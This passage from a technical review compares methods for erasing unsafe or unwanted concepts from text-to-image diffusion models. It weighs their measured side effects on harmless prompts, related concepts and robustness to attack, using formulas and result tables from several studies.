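Anyone who runs an open model can turn SLD off. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, proposed building the same kind of steering into the weights. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of the concept, not pictures of it.

It starts from a goal stated in probabilities. Let $P_{\theta^*}(x)$ be the original model's probability of producing a picture $x$, and $P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)$ the probability that the picture shows the concept $c$. The edited model should satisfy

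$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

so that a picture becomes less likely the more clearly it shows the concept. The strength $\eta$ sets how sharply. Bayes' rule gives $P(c\mid x)=P(x\mid c)\,P(c)/P(x)$. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to $x$ turns the goal into

$$\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)-\eta\,[\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x\mid c)-\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)]$$

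A diffusion model's noise predictions stand in for these gradients, so the target for training is

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)-\eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)]$$

This is the guidance formula with a negative scale, $s=-\eta$. At each training step, the model being edited produces a partly denoised picture of the concept. A frozen copy of the original model makes one prediction with the concept and one without, and the program combines them into the target. It then adjusts the edited model's weights to reduce $\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\text{target}}\rVert_2^2$. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 of these steps.

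The loss has a term only for the concept to be erased and none for other prompts, related or unrelated, a limitation that *CRCE* (2025) also identifies. Because all prompts share the same weights, training can also change how the model draws beds or beaches.

How far the change spreads depends on which weights training changes. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, which read the prompt, so its effect depends largely on the prompt naming the concept. This works well for an artist's style, but many I2P prompts lead to nudity without mentioning it, so Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for safety. ESD-u changes the other layers, which affect every image whatever the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that fine-tuning beyond cross-attention can significantly degrade the remaining concepts, so its experiments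 mainly use ESD-x.

Gandikota and colleagues tested how the strength of ESD's erasure affects a model's ability to generate everyday objects. They erased nudity with ESD-u at three strengths, generated images of ten kinds of object with the resulting models, and used an image classifier to identify the objects.

| Erasure strength $\eta$ | Nudity erased | Fall in object recognition | FID on COCO |
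|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% | 13.68 |
| 3 | 88% | 14% | 17.27 |
| 10 | 92% | 34% | |

Raising the strength from 3 to 10 erased four more percentage points of nudity and more than doubled the damage to objects such as churches and golf balls. The CLIP score missed the earlier part of this decline. It was 0.1585 at $\eta=1$ and 0.1586 at $\eta=3$, although the loss in recognition had doubled. (These scores are on a different scale from those of Meng and colleagues.)

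### Solving for new weights

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced training with a calculation that takes less than a minute. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes the matrices that turn the prompt's vectors into keys and values for cross-attention. The user supplies a set $E$ of concepts to edit and a set $P$ to preserve. The new matrix $W$ minimises

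$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert_2^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}c_j\rVert_2^2$$

For nudity, the target $v_i^*$ is the old matrix's output for an empty prompt, so the word "nudity" should come to mean nothing in particular. The second sum asks that the outputs for preserved concepts stay as they were. Minimising a sum of squares of this kind has an exact solution:

$$W=W_{\text{old}}+\sum_{c_i\in E}(v_i^*-W_{\text{old}}c_i)\,c_i^TM^{-1},\qquad M=\sum_{c\,\in\,E\cup P}c\,c^T$$

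The solution also shows where a side effect enters. Subtracting the old matrix and applying the difference to the vector $x$ of any other word gives

$$(W-W_{\text{old}})\,x=\sum_{c_i\in E}(v_i^*-W_{\text{old}}c_i)\,(c_i^TM^{-1}x)$$

The last bracket is a weighted overlap between the erased concept and the harmless word. If it is zero, the word keeps its old keys and values. Otherwise, they change in proportion to the overlap. Adding a concept to $P$ changes $M$, which reduces the overlap for that concept, but words on neither list are not protected this way. $M$ has no inverse when the lists are short, so practical versions add a further term, as *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains.

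UCE had little effect on benchmark scores but suppressed nudity less than ESD-u did. After UCE edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 to suppress nudity, the CLIP score on COCO was 31.26, against 31.32 for the base model, and FID was 14.84, against 14.49. The number of I2P images that NudeNet flagged fell by 49%. In the same comparison, ESD-u cut that number by 64% and lowered the CLIP score to 30.45.

Benchmark performance worsens sharply as more concepts are erased. In the UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues erased up to 1,000 artists' styles from one model. With 100 styles erased, the CLIP score was 30.08 and FID was 15.09. With 500 erased, the CLIP score fell to 21.06 and FID rose to 72.40, which means the model could no longer draw ordinary scenes properly. Artistic styles are not unsafe content, but a broad safety policy can also cover hundreds of concepts.

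### Training against attacks

An erased concept can often be recovered. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, attacked a model from which ESD had erased nudity, using an algorithm that searches for small changes to a prompt. The attack success rate was 73.24%. Their remedy, AdvUnlearn, includes the attacker in the training:

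$$\min_\theta\ \ell_u(\theta,c^*)\quad\text{where}\quad c^*=\underset{\lVert c'-c_e\rVert_0\le k}{\arg\min}\ \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,c')$$

The inner problem is to find an altered prompt $c^*$ that differs from the erased concept $c_e$ in at most $k$ word fragments and makes the edited model behave like the original. The outer problem is to change the weights to erase that prompt as well. Training alternates between the two.

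With ESD's loss as $\ell_u$, this made the model more robust but much worse at everything else.

| Model | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 16.7 |
| With ESD | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| With ESD and adversarial training | 43.48% | 26.48 |

Ordinary erasure raised FID by about 1.5, and making the erasure resistant to attack raised it by a further 8.3. A plausible reason is that the attacker keeps finding new phrases, so the training pushes an ever larger range of prompts, including some harmless ones, away from their original meaning.

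Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second term to the outer loss:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\tilde c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\tilde c)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\gamma$ is a weight, $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $\tilde c$ is drawn from a list of harmless prompts, so the term penalises any change in how the model processes them. They also found that training the text encoder gave better robustness, and a better balance between robustness and image quality, than training the denoising network. Several diffusion models can use the same protected text encoder. But the encoder processes every prompt, so a distortion in it affects all prompts, and the extra term directly protects only those similar to the ones on the list.

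### Learning from pairs of safe and unsafe pictures

ESD and UCE start from the name of a concept, while *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from pairs of unsafe and safe images. A language model wrote unsafe prompts for 723 concepts in seven categories, then rewrote each prompt to remove the unsafe part and change little else. Stable Diffusion generated an image from each version. The training set contained 15,690 of the resulting 23,690 pairs.

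AlignGuard learns from the pairs by direct preference optimisation, a technique that researchers developed for language models. Let $\Delta(x,p)$ be the edited model's error in predicting the noise added to picture $x$ under prompt $p$, minus the original model's error. A negative value means that the edited model finds the picture more plausible than the original does. For a preferred picture $x^+$ and a rejected one $x^-$, the loss is

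$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\Delta(x^+,p)-\Delta(x^-,p)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. The safe picture is always the preferred one. AlignGuard applies the loss once with the unsafe prompt, which teaches the model to answer it with a safe picture, and once with the safe prompt, which is meant to preserve its ability to follow harmless requests.

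Removing the second use of the loss lowered the CLIP score on COCO from 32.32 to 30.78 and raised FID from 70.96 to 74.82. The choice of preferred picture also matters. When Liu and colleagues trained the model to answer unsafe prompts with a black image, as a filter would, FID rose to 85.38 and the model became less safe.

Training could still cause side effects for two reasons. First, the harmless prompts are all rewrites of unsafe ones, so they cover few ordinary subjects such as kitchens or giraffes. Second, the loss depends only on the difference between the two values of $\Delta$, so training can reduce it by making both pictures less plausible, as long as the unsafe one's plausibility falls more.

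Liu and colleagues trained a separate "safety expert", a small set of matrices added to the model's weights, for each of seven categories. Because the experts can interfere with one another when applied together, the researchers finally merged them. They ran 100 unsafe prompts through all seven and, for each unit, kept the version from the expert that most often had the strongest response. The merged result adds no computation to generation.

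AlignGuard also trades usefulness for safety when it merges its experts. Averaging the experts left the CLIP score at 33.40, almost the base model's 33.52, with an unsafe rate of 14% on the researchers' own test prompts. Their merging method halved the unsafe rate to 7% but lowered the CLIP score to 32.32.

### Costs at stated levels of safety

A small benchmark loss means little without the unsafe rate, because a defence that does nothing would also leave benchmark scores unchanged. Two studies each report both measures for several defences under a single setup. Meng and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured its unsafe rate on I2P at 27%. Liu and colleagues used version 1.5 and measured a rate of 36%. The table gives changes from each study's base model.

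| Study and defence | Unsafe rate on I2P | Change in CLIP score | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues: SLD | 12% | −1.4 | +7.5 to +7.8 |
| Meng and colleagues: ESD | 20% | −0.87 | −0.64 |
| Meng and colleagues: InterpretDiffusion | 18% | −0.28 | +1.51 |
| Meng and colleagues: SafeGen | 11% | −0.67 | +4.74 |
| Liu and colleagues: SLD | 19% | −1.28 | +1.68 |
| Liu and colleagues: ESD | 25% | −3.91 | +3.21 |
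| Liu and colleagues: UCE | 30% | −1.51 | +2.24 |
| Liu and colleagues: AlignGuard | 11% | −1.20 | +1.19 |

The first row assumes a strength for SLD, because Meng and colleagues report one unsafe rate for it without giving the strength. The fall from 27% to 12% leaves 44% of the unsafe images, which lies between the medium and strong settings in the original SLD experiments. The table therefore uses the loss in benchmark performance at those two settings, which is nearly the same for both.

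InterpretDiffusion, like SLD, steers during sampling. SafeGen, from 2024, fine-tunes the model to suppress sexually explicit images. In this test it matched SLD's safety with a smaller loss in benchmark performance, although it still raised FID from 25.22 to 29.96. It also reduced the share of unsafe images in categories it was not designed to suppress, from 32% to 13% for violence and from 23% to 7% for illegal activity. Some of the images in these categories may also have contained nudity, or fine-tuning may have changed the model far beyond nudity, which would fit the rise in FID.

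AlignGuard had the lowest unsafe rate in its study and the smallest losses on standard benchmarks, but the comparison favoured it somewhat. The rival methods collapsed when Liu and colleagues used them to remove all 723 concepts, so the team gave them only the names of the seven categories, while AlignGuard had thousands of example pairs. The paper's text gives AlignGuard's unsafe rate on I2P as 8%, but its table lists that figure for a different model, SDXL, and 11% for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

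Neither study shows that safer methods consistently reduce performance on standard benchmarks more. ESD was less safe than AlignGuard but reduced performance more. The trade-off is clearer when a single method runs at several strengths, as with SLD.

### Why erasure can improve FID

Meng and colleagues found that ESD had an FID of 24.58, slightly better than the base model's 25.22, but a lower CLIP score, 30.41 compared with 31.28. Other teams found different changes for ESD.

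| Study | FID, base model | FID with ESD | CLIP score, base model | CLIP score with ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues (ESD paper) | 14.50 | 13.68 | 0.1592 | 0.1585 |
| Gandikota and colleagues (UCE paper) | 14.49 | 14.16 | 31.32 | 30.45 |
| Meng and colleagues | 25.22 | 24.58 | 31.28 | 30.41 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 16.7 | 18.18 | | |
| Liu and colleagues | 69.77 | 72.98 | 33.52 | 29.61 |

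FID improved in three studies and got worse in two. Liu and colleagues had ESD remove seven categories instead of nudity alone, which probably explains why they measured the largest losses. Their FIDs are all high partly because they used only 3,000 captions. Zhang and colleagues erased only nudity and FID still got worse, so erasing nudity doesn't reliably improve it.

The ESD paper suggests that FID might improve because COCO contains no nudity, so a model that never draws nudity may produce a set of pictures closer to COCO's photographs. FID measures the distance from those photographs, not from the base model's pictures, so it can stay the same or improve even when the model's output has changed considerably. With the base model's own pictures as the reference, the UCE paper reports an FID of 3.73 for ESD-u and 1.82 for UCE. By that measure, ESD-u altered the pictures about twice as much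 as UCE did, although its FID against photographs was better.

The CLIP score is ambiguous in a similar way. In the UCE paper, real COCO photographs scored 30.41 with their own captions, lower than the base model's pictures. Guidance makes generated pictures match the prompt more emphatically than photographs do. ESD's score of 30.45 is 0.87 below the base model's but about the same as the photographs'. The drop may mean that ESD's pictures omit things the caption mentions, or only that they look less exaggerated.

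Erasing ten artists with UCE raised the CLIP score from 31.32 to 31.48, and erasing one improved FID slightly. Erasure is unlikely to make a model better at following ordinary captions, so changes of one or two tenths of a point are probably noise. The losses from weak SLD (0.05) and from using UCE to erase nudity (0.06) are even smaller.

A COCO comparison can show whether a defence changes ordinary pictures on average, and the larger changes in these tables are far beyond noise. But the average can hide severe damage to a few subjects. If 2% of captions each lost 10 CLIP points, which would ruin those pictures, the average would fall by only 0.2. The theory of entanglement predicts this kind of loss, concentrated on harmless subjects close to the erased one, and everyday captions seldom mention those subjects. Tests aimed at related concepts and detailed prompts are better at finding it.

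The average CLIP score also combines different kinds of loss. In the test by Meng and colleagues, Stable Diffusion's safety checker lowered the score from 31.28 to 30.21. The checker never alters the images it lets through, so the drop must come from the images it withheld. Someone who saw only the score could mistake over-refusal for damage to the model.

Liu and colleagues ran the detectors on images that undefended Stable Diffusion generated from COCO captions, and the detectors flagged 6% of them as unsafe. If most of those flags were false positives, a model that produced no unsafe images could still have a measured unsafe rate of about 6%, and AlignGuard's 11% on I2P is closer to the best measurable result than it looks.

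### Newer methods and newer models

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to reduce side effects by making the change smaller or more local. *Empty SPACE* repeats UCE's calculation in rounds and produces a matrix with many zeros. *Detect-and-Guide* (2025) looks for unsafe content during sampling before it steers, whereas SLD does not check whether steering is needed. OrthoEraser's projection also aims to reduce side effects.

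*Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports one of the lowest unsafe rates, using a method that adjusts the cross-attention maps during image generation. A vision-language model flagged only 16 of its images for I2P prompts, or 1.7%, which was 79% fewer than for the undefended model. These figures imply a test of roughly 940 images, about a fifth of I2P, and an unsafe rate of about 8% without any defence, much lower than the 27% to 39% in other studies. In the same experiments, ESD produced more unsafe images than the base model, whereas its developers measured an 83% reduction. Safety rankings can evidently depend as much on the prompts and the detector as on the defences.

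The method also had a higher CLIP score than the undefended model on unsafe prompts, a sign that its images kept the harmless part of each request. This score doesn't measure the safety tax, which concerns prompts that needed no correction.

Newer architectures raise a different problem, because some of the older methods do not fit them. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) describes ESD in its original form as fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, which uses flow matching. The idea behind ESD still applies, however. A flow-matching model predicts a velocity $v$ instead of noise, but it can make one prediction with a concept and one without, so the training target becomes

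$$v_{\text{target}}=v_{\theta^*}(x_t)-\eta\,[v_{\theta^*}(x_t,c)-v_{\theta^*}(x_t)]$$

*FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a baseline that combines this kind of loss with a penalty on attention to the words that name the concept. It also describes DVE, a method related to SLD that treats a concept as a direction in the velocity field and needs no training. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure as maximising a reward. These methods can have the same side effects as their predecessors, because fine-tuning still changes weights that all prompts share, and steering along a concept's direction still affects harmless concepts that overlap with it. If a reward measures only the absence of nudity, training may also damage the rest of the picture, since the reward does not penalise that.

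UCE's calculation applies to any model with linear cross-attention projections, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), which uses it as a baseline for that reason. MACE, an extension of UCE that can erase up to 100 concepts, applies to fewer models. It depends on the step-by-step denoising of diffusion models, so it cannot work on models that generate an image piece by piece. UCE is also harder to apply to transformers such as Flux, where text and image attend to each other, so the vectors for a word change from layer to layer and with the picture. A matrix calculated from the text encoder's output would be exact only at the first layer.

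Quality losses measured on Stable Diffusion 1.4 are therefore a weak guide to the losses the same idea would cause on a current model. AlignGuard's results vary even among three versions of Stable Diffusion that share the older design. It lowered the CLIP score by a similar amount on all three, between 0.86 and 1.20 points. But FID rose by 1.19 on version 1.5, by 1.54 on version 2.1 and by 6.30 on the larger SDXL, where the unsafe rate on I2P fell from 31% to 8%.

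## Tests for damage to concepts related to the one removed

A defended model can score well on everyday captions and still have lost the ability to draw certain harmless things. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested the same models for both captions and harmless objects in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. They used several methods to erase five of ten kinds of object, such as churches and golf balls, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then prompted the edited models for the other five and counted a picture as correct if the right label was among an image classifier's top five guesses.

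| Method | Other five objects recognised | CLIP score on COCO | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 26.4 | 16.1 |
| AP | 79.9% | 26.1 | 16.3 |
| MACE | 72.8% | 24.9 | 16.9 |
| CA | 66.5% | 25.8 | 16.6 |
| ESD | 56.1% | 24.5 | 17.9 |
| UCE | 49.5% | 21.4 | 19.1 |

After CA, the model failed on about a third of the pictures of objects it was supposed to keep, although its CLIP score fell by only 0.6 and its FID rose by only 0.5.

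A targeted test starts from the erased concept instead of a fixed set of captions. Researchers choose harmless concepts, usually close to the erased one, and generate pictures of them with the original and the edited model. If $G_0(j)$ is the share of pictures in which a classifier recognises concept $j$ before the edit, and $G_e(j)$ the share after erasing concept $e$, the damage is

$$\Delta(e,j)=G_0(j)-G_e(j)$$

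### EraseBench

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to more than 100 concepts. Its benchmark, EraseBench, covers four kinds of relation: objects that look alike (cat and tiger), artists with similar styles (Van Gogh and Cézanne), members of the same category (goldfish and guppy), and things people often name together (lock and key). Language models helped propose the related concepts, and people removed any that image generators already drew badly.

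The researchers tested five erasure methods on Stable Diffusion: ESD, UCE, MACE, AdvUnlearn and Receler. Receler adds small trained layers that remove the concept from the output of cross-attention. Each concept had at least ten prompts, with ten images per prompt. The table gives the share of images in which CLIP, used as the classifier, recognised the requested concept.

| Method | Erased object | Its synonyms | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired objects |
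|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

Four methods lowered the model's score on similar objects by about 20 percentage points. UCE lowered it by only 2.3 points, but also left the erased object recognisable in 42% of pictures. Weak erasure can't fully explain UCE's small side effects, because UCE and MACE erased target artists about equally well (21.1% and 20.2% remained) and UCE still preserved similar artists better.

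Results for single concepts show that the damage can be confined to concepts close to the erased one. After Receler erased "cat", recognition of tigers fell from 100% to 27% and of lynxes from 94% to 12%. Recognition of houses and hot-air balloons stayed at 100% with all five methods, so a test using only unrelated objects would have found no safety tax.

These figures for single concepts are noisy. For example, when UCE erased "seal", the share of pictures recognised as seals rose from 53% to 74%. CLIP may confuse a seal with close alternatives such as a sea lion, so averages over many concepts are more reliable.

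Amara and colleagues also used Gecko, a question-answering test similar to TIFA, to check whether pictures matched the details of their prompts. They scored 6,246 pairs of prompts and pictures, covering four erased concepts. On prompts that did not mention the erased concept, the original model scored 77.6. UCE reduced this to 74.3, AdvUnlearn to 68.6 and MACE to 67.9, and all three drops were statistically significant. Many of the questions concern the background, which often remains after erasure. After MACE erased "cat", for example, a prompt for a tiger on a rocky outcrop produced some of the scenery but no tiger. On questions about whether an object visually similar to the erased concept was present, the score fell from 89.0% to 83.1% for AdvUnlearn, 80.3% for UCE and 67.1% for MACE.

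A picture can also show the right object but with visible distortions. Amara and colleagues scored pictures for such distortions using a model trained on human ratings, with higher scores for cleaner pictures. Erasing "cat" lowered the score for related concepts from 87.7 to 74.6 with AdvUnlearn, 73.5 with MACE and 72.4 with UCE. UCE had preserved recognition best in the main test, but here its pictures were slightly more distorted than those from the other two methods. For the other three targets tested, UCE scored better than both.

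Eleven participants each compared 50 pairs of pictures showing concepts that the researchers had not erased, with one picture in each pair from the original model and one from a model edited with UCE. They judged the original model's pictures better overall, less distorted and, by a smaller margin, more faithful to the prompt. Nine other people made similar comparisons for AdvUnlearn, and most also preferred the original pictures. The study was small, and the 11 participants came from the researchers' own institution, but its results agree with the automatic scores.

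### Protecting related concepts

An obvious remedy is to give the method a list of concepts to leave alone, called a retain set. Examples include the harmless prompts that AdvUnlearn uses in training and the concepts that UCE preserves. Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added related animals, such as the tiger and the panther, to the retain set one at a time.

Protecting the related animals improved their pictures, though they were still worse than the original model's. Protecting unrelated concepts such as houses and boats did not prevent the distortions. But as the researchers protected more cat-like animals, cats gradually reappeared. The evidence for this is example pictures, not rates, so it is unclear how much protection a developer gains for a given loss of safety. The result fits the geometry of overlapping concepts, because an edit that must leave tigers unchanged can remove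 less of "cat". Protecting swimwear and classical sculpture might weaken the removal of nudity in the same way.

Erasing a concept together with its synonyms, such as "cat" with "kitten", worked better than erasing a single concept. The average distortion score for similar objects was 78.3 with synonyms and 71.9 without them. Adding unrelated concepts to the erasure gave no such benefit (71.4).

The side effects also depend on what the model draws in place of the erased concept. Many methods redirect the concept to an empty prompt. Bui and colleagues compared seven replacements for each of several concepts. A synonym caused the least damage but hardly erased anything. Unrelated replacements did as much damage as the empty prompt. The best choice was a closely related concept, such as another breed of spaniel in place of the erased one.

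Their own method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, searches for such a replacement automatically. In the ten-object test, the classifier recognized the objects to be preserved in 95.6% of pictures, compared with 97.6% for the original model, and no longer found the erased objects in 95.7% of pictures. Amara and colleagues had less success redirecting "Van Gogh" to "Post-Impressionism", possibly because they chose a broad category instead of a closely related concept.

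### The Side Effect Evaluation benchmark

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested more detailed descriptions. Its benchmark combines each of 79 kinds of object from COCO with a size, a colour and a material. Each attribute has three possible values or can be absent, which gives $4^3=64$ descriptions per object and 5,056 prompts in all. Erasing "car" should also remove "small red car" and leave everything else intact.

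The researchers tested UCE, MACE, ESD and AdvUnlearn, along with RECE, which makes repeated edits similar to UCE's, and SPM, which adds a small adapter to the model. They generated four pictures per prompt. The table gives the results with CLIP as the checker. Three question-answering models gave similar figures.

| Method | Erased concepts still drawn | Concepts to be preserved | Attribute on the wrong object |
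|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |

Every method lost at least 25 percentage points on concepts it should have preserved, and the loss was greater for concepts closer to the target. The results show no sign of a trade-off between erasure and preservation across methods, since SPM and ESD erased the least and also preserved the least.

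Erasing a concept can damage related concepts and still leave parts of the target intact. In one example, the model failed to draw a blue chair after any of the methods erased "blue couch". But when a whole category such as "vehicle" was erased, the models still drew its members, such as cars. In eight of eleven categories, this happened in roughly 80% or more of pictures. "Violence" is also a broad category, so a developer may have to erase many narrower concepts to cover it, and the damage grows with the number of concepts erased.

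The last column of the table measures attribute leakage, in which a property that the prompt gives to one object appears on another. Suppose a model no longer draws benches and a user asks for a wooden bench and a bird. The word "wooden" still influences the picture, and the attention maps of Saha and colleagues show that influence moving from the bench to the bird, which comes out wooden. The original model made such mistakes in 35% of pictures, and erasure raised the rate to between 52% and 61%.

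This kind of leakage occurs only when a prompt names the erased concept. If the concept is unsafe, the prompt is usually not benign, so the error is not part of the safety tax. The error becomes part of the tax when the erased word also has a harmless meaning, such as "nude" for a shade of lipstick.

### How far the damage spreads

Bui and colleagues mapped in more detail how damage spreads. They chose 25 concepts in five groups (dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment), erased them one at a time and generated 500 pictures of each concept with every edited model. The results form a graph in which each concept is a node and the link from $e$ to $j$ has strength $\Delta(e,j)$.

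The strong links were mostly between concepts in the same group. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, badly damaged other dog concepts but left most of the rest intact. Erasing one concept could also damage a second more than erasing the second damaged the first.

Two concepts, "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small housing for church bells), were exceptions to this pattern. Both got worse whichever concept the researchers erased, and the model had drawn them correctly only about 60% of the time before any edit. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the exceptions were "bell cote" and "projector". Erasing any concept, even an unrelated one, may therefore damage concepts that a model has learned poorly.

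This local pattern agrees with the EraseBench results, in which houses and balloons were unharmed. It fits less well with the losses of 25 to 39 points that Saha and colleagues measured across all the concepts to be preserved. Their prompts may explain part of the difference, because a request for a "small red wooden car" depends on several words that an edit can disturb.

The studies also disagree about UCE, which preserved other concepts best in EraseBench and the Side Effect Evaluation but worst in the ten-object test. In EraseBench, it removed one concept at a time and left many traces of it. In the ten-object test, it removed five concepts at once, and the classifier no longer found them in any picture. A ranking of methods is therefore valid only for a given number of erased concepts and a given thoroughness of removal.

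### Side effects and resistance to attack

Thorough erasure matters because users can try to recover an erased concept. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) erased one of ten objects or one of three artistic styles from each model. They applied two attacks to these models and also measured how well the models drew unrelated concepts.

| Method | Success of attack A | Success of attack B | Unrelated concepts recognised |
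|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 26.8% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 21.0% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 7.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 31.8% | 16.6% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 3.7% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 6.2% | 10.3% | 60.4% |
| Gradient Ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 52.2% |

The three methods that best resisted attack A did the most damage to unrelated concepts. Gradient Ascent trains the model to be less likely to draw the concept being removed. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then changes the original in the opposite direction. Lu and colleagues suggest that such methods destroy the model's knowledge of the concept, whereas UCE and ESD mostly steer the model away from the concept and leave the knowledge in place.

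Greater resistance to attack does not always bring a proportional loss of unrelated concepts. Attack A succeeded less than half as often against ESD-u as against UCE, while ESD-u scored less than five points lower on unrelated concepts. RECE resisted attack B better than Task Vector did and preserved unrelated concepts much better. But no method in the comparison kept the success rates of both attacks below 15% and recognition of unrelated concepts above 61%.

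### From cats and painters to unsafe content

Most of these experiments erased concepts of animals, household objects or painters. Lu and colleagues state that their study did not cover abstract ideas such as violence. Erasing nudity may have different effects from erasing "cat", since nudity can appear in any picture of a person and has no sharp boundary. Applying the results to safety measures is therefore partly inference.

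EraseBench includes a subset of explicit and sensitive concepts, each paired with something a model should still draw. The pairs include nudity and the Venus de Milo, fighting and boxing, and bikinis and gymnastic clothing. Amara and colleagues summarise the results in a single number. If $E$, $S$ and $R$ are the percentages of pictures in which CLIP recognises the erased concept, its synonyms and the related concepts, the score is the harmonic mean

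$$H=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{100-E}+\frac{1}{100-S}+\frac{1}{R}}$$

| Method | Similar objects, all (explicit only) | Same category, all (explicit only) | Paired concepts, all (explicit only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 49.3 (63.2) | 51.1 (62.6) | 77.9 (76.1) |
| AdvUnlearn | 69.9 (67.7) | 71.9 (58.3) | 74.4 (71.3) |
| Receler | 77.6 (68.5) | 59.7 (56.3) | 75.0 (74.9) |

The scores for explicit concepts are in the same range as the others, so the methods clearly have problems there too. But a low score can come from incomplete erasure as easily as from damage to related concepts, so the subset doesn't isolate the safety tax. Many of its targets, including kimonos, tattoos and the Christian cross, would be harmless under most policies. Some pairs are also hard to separate even in principle. For example, a model that loses "gun" is supposed to keep "weapon".

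There is less direct evidence on nudity. Bui and colleagues erased "nudity" and "gun" and found little effect on their 25 objects, apart from the two fragile ones. None of those objects is closely related to nudity, so the test could not detect damage concentrated in related concepts.

*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tested concepts more closely related to nudity, namely body features that do not count as nudity. SalUn, which learns from unsafe pictures, removed these features the most, because the model had learned to associate the whole human body with nudity. The medium setting of SLD removed them the least. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) used the same software to compare twelve methods for erasing nudity, and also found substantial trade-offs between erasure and quality. Differences between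 earlier test set-ups had hidden these trade-offs.

### Harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones

Another approach is to test benign prompts whose images resemble unsafe ones. In *AEGIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a chef chopping red tomatoes as a look-alike for violence and a mannequin in beige shapewear for nudity. Their defence, also called AEGIS, acts on the few attention units through which unsafe content enters the image and pushes the units' output away from that content when it appears.

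The study reports CLIP scores for ordinary prompts and look-alikes, so readers can compare the two losses. The table gives changes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 for defences against violence, and the success rate of one set of adversarial prompts. SAFREE acts on the encoded prompt, and CAD prunes parts of the model associated with the concept.

| Defence | Change on ordinary prompts | Change on look-alikes | Attack success rate |
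|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 65% |
| SLD, weak | −0.12 | +0.17 | 54% |
| SLD, medium | −0.68 | −1.45 | 32% |
| SLD, strong | −1.41 | −2.54 | 5% |
| ESD-u | −0.28 | −0.31 | 30% |
| UCE | −2.63 | −1.47 | 15% |
| CAD | −0.21 | −1.34 | 12% |
| SAFREE | −0.88 | −2.70 | 8% |
| AEGIS | −0.19 | +1.51 | 0% |

For medium and strong SLD, CAD and SAFREE, the loss on look-alikes was about two to six times the loss on ordinary prompts, as we would expect if damage concentrates near the unsafe concept. UCE was an exception, with a larger loss on ordinary prompts than on look-alikes. Weak SLD and ESD-u did little harm to look-alikes but also let many attacks through.

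Each concept had only five look-alike prompts, so these differences are suggestive at best. For nudity, several defences scored higher than the undefended model, and the three SLD settings hardly differed. A defence that left harmless pictures alone would score the same as the base model, so the gain for AEGIS means that either it changed these pictures too or five prompts are too few to measure such effects.

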